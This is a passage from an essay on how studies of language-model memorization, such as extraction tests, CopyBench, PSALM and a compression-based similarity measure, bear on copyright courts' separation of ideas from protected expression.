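An author's expert might show that disabling a small part of a model stops it from reciting her novel while its other abilities survive. This would be strong evidence against the claim that the model was merely good at guessing. But the studies that located memorized passages all identified them by what the models could produce. Merullo and colleagues could suppress passages they had not identified, but the affected texts can't be identified from the numbers they removed. No current method can list the books in a model, or read one out, from the weights alone. The author would still need an extraction test to show that the weights contain her book.

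If a developer's expert produces a graph of Claude planning a rhyme, or a similar graph for prose, the judge should ask how the expert chose the example. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. Even a successful graph explains only part of the computation, because the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, and several of the recitation studies found that attention heads were crucial to recitation.

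An explanation may also be right for one passage and wrong for the next. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure of curvature shows when an image generator has started to memorize its training data, but not how many copies of a particular picture the data contained. Such a measure could help a court judge how a developer trained its model, but a photographer might learn nothing from it about her own picture.

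The evidence also comes from a small set of models. Most of the studies of recitation used Pythia, GPT-Neo or OLMo, none with more than 12 billion weights, because researchers need the training data as well as the model. *Guess or Recall?* gives this reason for using Pythia. None of these studies examined Llama 3.1 70B's memory of *Harry Potter*, the sort of case courts will hear. The research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product, came from the company that made it, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without the model's weights.

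Even with access to the weights, an opposing expert might get different results. Eichin and colleagues tried to reproduce a published list of passages that the Pythia models had memorized, using the same public models, and between 10% and 20% of the passages failed the exact-match test. They attribute this to small numerical differences in their hardware and software, since most of the tokens still matched. A failed exact match may therefore depend on the expert's computer, so a court that orders such a test would need to specify the equipment and allow for near matches.

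## Whether measurements can tell ideas from expression

Most experiments on memorization compare a model's words with an author's. A court deciding whether an output infringes first sets aside the parts of the author's work that copyright does not protect, such as facts, ideas and stock elements, and then considers whether the output is too similar to the rest. An experiment must also separate protected from unprotected material to show whether training analyses books or takes their expression.

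### How courts compare two works

Judge Learned Hand described the difficulty in *Nichols v. Universal* (Second Circuit, 1930). A playwright had sued over a film that, like her play, was about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry. Hand pointed out that one can describe any play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its incidents, and that at some point the description covers only the playwright's ideas and not her expression. He ruled for the studio and added that nobody had ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever could.

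American appeals courts have since developed several tests, which Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) survey in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*. In the Second Circuit, a court considers whether the defendant copied at all, and then whether he took too much in the judgment of ordinary people. In a 1946 case about Cole Porter's songs, the test was whether Porter had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he had wronged the plaintiff.

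The Ninth Circuit uses a two-part test. The extrinsic part compares objective features, such as plot and setting, often with expert help. The intrinsic part depends on an ordinary reader's overall impression. For software, many courts follow *Computer Associates v. Altai* (Second Circuit, 1992). They break a program into levels of abstraction, filter out the unprotected elements at each level, and compare what remains.

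Scholars have complained about these tests for decades. Mark Lemley thinks the Second Circuit has its method backwards, because ordinary people can recognise copying but may need an expert to tell them whether the copied part was protected. Judges and juries also disagree about the same evidence. In 2019 a jury found that Katy Perry's song "Dark Horse" had infringed a Christian rap song by copying a repeated eight-note figure, and awarded about $2.8 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict because the figure was made of common musical elements that copyright did not protect, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with her in 2022.

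### Matches that copyright hardly protects

A program that searches for matching words doesn't separate protected expression from unprotected material. Haviv and colleagues point out that extraction studies have recovered phone numbers, cryptographic keys, book titles and characters' names, none of which copyright protects. They also list idioms and stock pictures, such as the blank mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts. They distinguish thin protection from thick protection. A factual news article gets thin protection, which covers it only against near-exact copying, while a novel gets thick protection, which also covers its distinctive characters and story.

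When Cooper and colleagues tested 200 whole books, much of the text they extracted from most of them was copyright notices, publishers' addresses, author biographies, and lists of page numbers left over from converting e-books to plain text. Other passages were quotations from Dante, John Stuart Mill or government documents. A lawyer who learns that a model memorized 1% of a novel therefore has to read the passages to find out whether they include any of the novelist's own prose.

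Counting very short matches makes it even harder to tell ideas from expression. Liu and Mireshghallah trained commercial models further and reported that the models could then reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measurement is invalid. Liu and Mireshghallah gave a model a plot summary of each excerpt, collected 100 attempts at writing it, and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book, so a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could count.

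Copyright is unlikely to protect five ordinary words, which fall far short of the usual 50-token minimum (about 37 words, according to Cooper). Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are genuine. The 85–90% figure is much weaker evidence. Cooper published the criticism because people considering lawsuits had asked about citing the study.

### Copying without matching words

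Word matching also misses copying that copyright covers. A French translation of an English novel shares hardly any words with it, but American law gives the author control over translations. A retelling that changes every sentence can infringe too if it keeps enough of the novel's particular plot and characters.

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this kind of copying. The researchers chose 118 copyrighted novels with plot summaries from CliffsNotes, a publisher of study guides, and used GPT-4 to list about twenty important events from each. They gave models an opening based on one event and asked for an original story. A second model checked which of the listed events appeared in the story, and a program searched for the characters' names. The researchers counted a story as copied if the overlap passed a threshold of five events or three characters.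 To measure near-verbatim copying, they gave models 200 words from a novel and compared the continuation with the novel's next 50 words.

| Model | Near-verbatim copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, with word-for-word copying blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained further to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
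| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The blocking software in the third row rejected any token that would complete a sequence copied from the books. It removed almost all the near-verbatim copying but left the copying of events and characters unchanged. A filter that checks a chatbot's answers against a list of memorized passages could have the same weakness.

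The event and character scores are rough. When people checked a sample, they disagreed with about a third of the events the second model reported. The program was nearly always right about characters, but it checked only their names, and copyright does not protect a name by itself. The event scores also count stock events, so a story could score for including a death or a wedding. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to draw legal conclusions from the results.

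#### Knowledge of a story

Researchers also differ on whether to treat a model's knowledge of a novel as a benefit or as a sign of copyright risk. Chen and colleagues asked models questions about the books and counted correct answers as a benefit, because anyone may use facts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Copyright Detective*, include similar questions, such as the name of Winston Smith's apartment building in *1984*, in a system for detecting copyright risk. The system also calculates similarity scores, ranging from exact matching to similarity of meaning, which they describe as a technical proxy for infringement and not a legal finding.

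A court could side with either team. The facts in a novel are invented, and in 1998 the Second Circuit held that a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed copyright because the show's writers had made those facts up. A chatbot that names Winston Smith's building reproduces far less. The same ability can therefore count as learning or as copying, depending on how much of the fictional world the model reproduces and for what purpose.

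### Separating wording from meaning

Researchers can separate ideas from expression if they control the training data. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and added one sentence from each pair to the training data. They then tested whether the model gave that sentence a higher probability than the other. Because the meanings match, a higher probability is evidence that the model memorized the wording.

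They also trained models on many rewordings of the same made-up biographies. These models could still give details such as a person's university when the question used new wording. When the biographies recurred often and the question gave only the person's name, the larger of these models did better than one trained on exact copies. An experiment can therefore show that a model has learned a text's facts without depending on one fixed wording.

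The method works poorly for novels. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in a biography, so whatever survives rewording is free to use. But a novel's plot and characters also survive rewording, and copyright may protect them. A model trained only on plot summaries and fan discussions could learn a protected story without processing a page of the book.

#### Scoring style, plot and character

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, use one language model to judge the output of another. The ten evaluators in their framework, PSALM, are based on European copyright law. They score features such as writing style, narrative voice, plot and character, and also consider parody, quotation and whether the similarities are stock elements. After further training on translated historical Dutch literature, Llama 3.2 models produced outputs more similar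 to those works on every dimension that bears on infringement, beyond what verbatim recall could explain. A procedure meant to make the models forget the works reduced the similarity but left traces of it.

The scores for style are hard to use in court, because a general style is an idea that anyone may adopt. The models also had noticeable scores before they were trained on the Dutch works, so the scores must partly reflect other things, such as the conventions of the period or earlier exposure to similar books. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to validate the scores. They cite an earlier system, AIStorySimilarity, that agreed fairly well with human readers on plot and character (correlations of 0.72 to 0.85). Agreement on how alike two stories are does not show that the system can identify which similarities the law protects.

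Pictures of characters are easier to score. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) converts video frames and reference images of 50 copyrighted concepts into lists of numbers and finds the closest match. This can show that a video resembles Super Mario, whose distinctive appearance copyright protects. It can't separate Mario from the idea of a plumber in a video game, which anyone may use, unless the comparison also includes plumbers that other artists drew.

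### How much the original helps

Scheffler and colleagues propose a measure that can handle paraphrase and translation. They measure how much easier it becomes to describe the accused work when one has the original:

$$\text{similarity}(x,y) = C(y \mid b) - C(y \mid b, x)$$

Here $x$ is the original, $y$ is the accused work, and $b$ is background material that anyone may use, including the unprotected parts of both works. $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs $y$, plus a small penalty for its running time. In a lawsuit, each side would submit the shortest program it could write. The author's program could use $x$, but the defendant's could not use the protected parts of $x$. If the defendant's program came to 20,000 bits and the author's to 5,000, the similarity would be the difference, 15,000 bits. If access to $x$ did not help, the similarity would be zero.

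The measure would give a translated novel a high similarity to the original, because a short program could produce something close to the translation from the novel and ordinary translation software. A count of differing letters would treat the translation as almost entirely new. A language model could provide a practical estimate of the measure by calculating the probability of $y$ with and without $x$ in its prompt and converting both into bits. The model must not have trained on $x$, or the probability calculated without $x$ in the prompt would still reflect it.

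Scheffler and colleagues applied their measure to well-known cases and reached the same results as the courts, but those results depended heavily on what they put into $b$. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy listings from a telephone company's directory. The measure gives a similarity near zero because Scheffler and colleagues treated nearly the whole directory as background, following the Court's finding that nobody owned it. They therefore started from the Court's answer about what was protected, a limitation they accept. They leave judges to decide what to filter out and how many bits are too many.

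### A continuation of *Sandman Slim*

These measures give different results for the same passage. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the opening of *Sandman Slim*, they could not identify any text copied from the novel beyond the prompt. But Llama named the narrator James Stark, nicknamed him Sandman Slim, and wrote that he had spent eleven years in Hell and hated a man called Mason Faim. None of these details were in the prompt. After about 500 words, Llama began repeating the opening.

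The passage opens by repeating Kadrey's own text, which the researchers had supplied. A word-matching test that excludes this opening gives the passage a score of zero, while one that includes it would find a long match. The experts in Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta looked for matching tokens, so their method would not have counted Llama's version of his character.

*CopyBench* would probably not count the passage as copying either. The passage has only two of the novel's characters, since Stark and Sandman Slim are the same person, and the threshold is three. It also has perhaps three of the novel's events, fewer than the required five. PSALM might give it a high score for narrative voice because both texts have a jaded narrator who talks like a private detective, but much of that voice comes from a long tradition of crime fiction.

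Suppose the passage takes 2,200 bits to describe without the novel, and the novel shortens the description by 150 bits by supplying the names, the years in Hell and the feud. The similarity under Scheffler and colleagues' measure is then 150 bits, or about 7% of the total. It stays at 150 if a judge thinks those details help to make Stark a protected character, but falls almost to zero if the judge treats them as unprotected, because they then go into the background.

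A court would have to decide whether Stark is distinctive enough for copyright to protect him apart from the novel's sentences. It would also ask whether demons, revenge and a hard-drinking narrator are stock elements of the genre, and whether an ordinary reader would think the passage had taken too much. It would need to know where Llama got the details, too. Cooper and colleagues note that the novel never refers to its hero simply as "James Stark". The publisher's description does, and it also mentions the eleven years in Hell. Llama may therefore have learned these details from advertisements and reviews, even though Meta trained it on the novel.

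One could check this by giving the same opening to models trained on web pages but not on the book. If they also wrote about James Stark, the passage would be poor evidence that Llama had learned anything from the novel itself.

### Whether a model could have a feature for expression

If a model represented expression internally, an expert could look for that representation and avoid some of these comparisons. *ISACL* (2025) describes a system that uses a model's internal activity to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will leak copyrighted training text. *Inner-Probe* (2024) proposes another method that examines the model's internals, and criticises earlier detectors for reducing infringement to simple changes, such as cropping a text or translating it into another language and back.

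If the makers of such a detector label passages from copyrighted books as risky, it may learn to recognise those books. The books also contain facts, clichés and quotations from other authors, so the detector could be useful for blocking outputs without having identified expression.

No one can determine from the weights alone whether a passage is an author's expression. Suppose a model has memorized a line from a novel, and a scholar then discovers that the novelist took it from a forgotten poem of 1850. The line was never the novelist's expression, but the discovery doesn't change the weights. Haviv and colleagues add that courts filter a work as of the time of the alleged infringement, so an invention that other writers have since adopted can become a convention of the genre. That change would not alter the weights of a model that had already been trained.

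An expert could instead measure how common an element is in other works. Haviv and colleagues suggest using generative models for this, since the models train on enormous numbers of works and may reflect what is usual. But training data contains many copies of some works. Llama gives the sentences of the first Harry Potter novel very high probabilities, so a measure that treated predictable text as generic would classify much of the novel as cliché. Haviv and colleagues say that fame doesn't end a work's protection. A better measure would count the authors who used an element independently, but a court would still have to decide how many are enough to make it common property.

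### Experts in music and software

Courts face the same difficulty with music and software, and they still use experts. In *Altai*, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, to help compare two programs. Altai had copied about 30% of one version of its program from a competitor, and then had programmers who had not worked on that version rewrite it. Davis helped the court work out why the new version still resembled the competitor's program, and the judges found that it did not infringe. Musicologists did similar work in the "Dark Horse" case, comparing the eight-note figure with older tunes. In both cases, experts broke the works into parts and explained where they came from, and judges decided which parts the law protected.

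Measurements of a model's output could support the same procedure. An expert could search earlier novels for narrators who return from Hell and calculate Scheffler and colleagues' measure twice, once with each side's list of unprotected elements. If the two figures were close, the judge would know that the dispute over the lists hardly affected the result. Haviv and colleagues also recommend checking whether the similarity persists across different prompts and whether it would arise without access to the original. This evidence would clarify what the parties disagree about, though it would not end the disagreement, as the "Dark Horse" jury showed.

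This approach works less well for a claim about the weights, because an expert has nothing to compare with the novel until the model writes something. The result then depends on the prompt, and one passage about James Stark is weak evidence of how much of Kadrey's story the model holds. An expert would need many stories from many prompts, as in *CopyBench*, and the court would have to decide how many must resemble the novel, and how closely.
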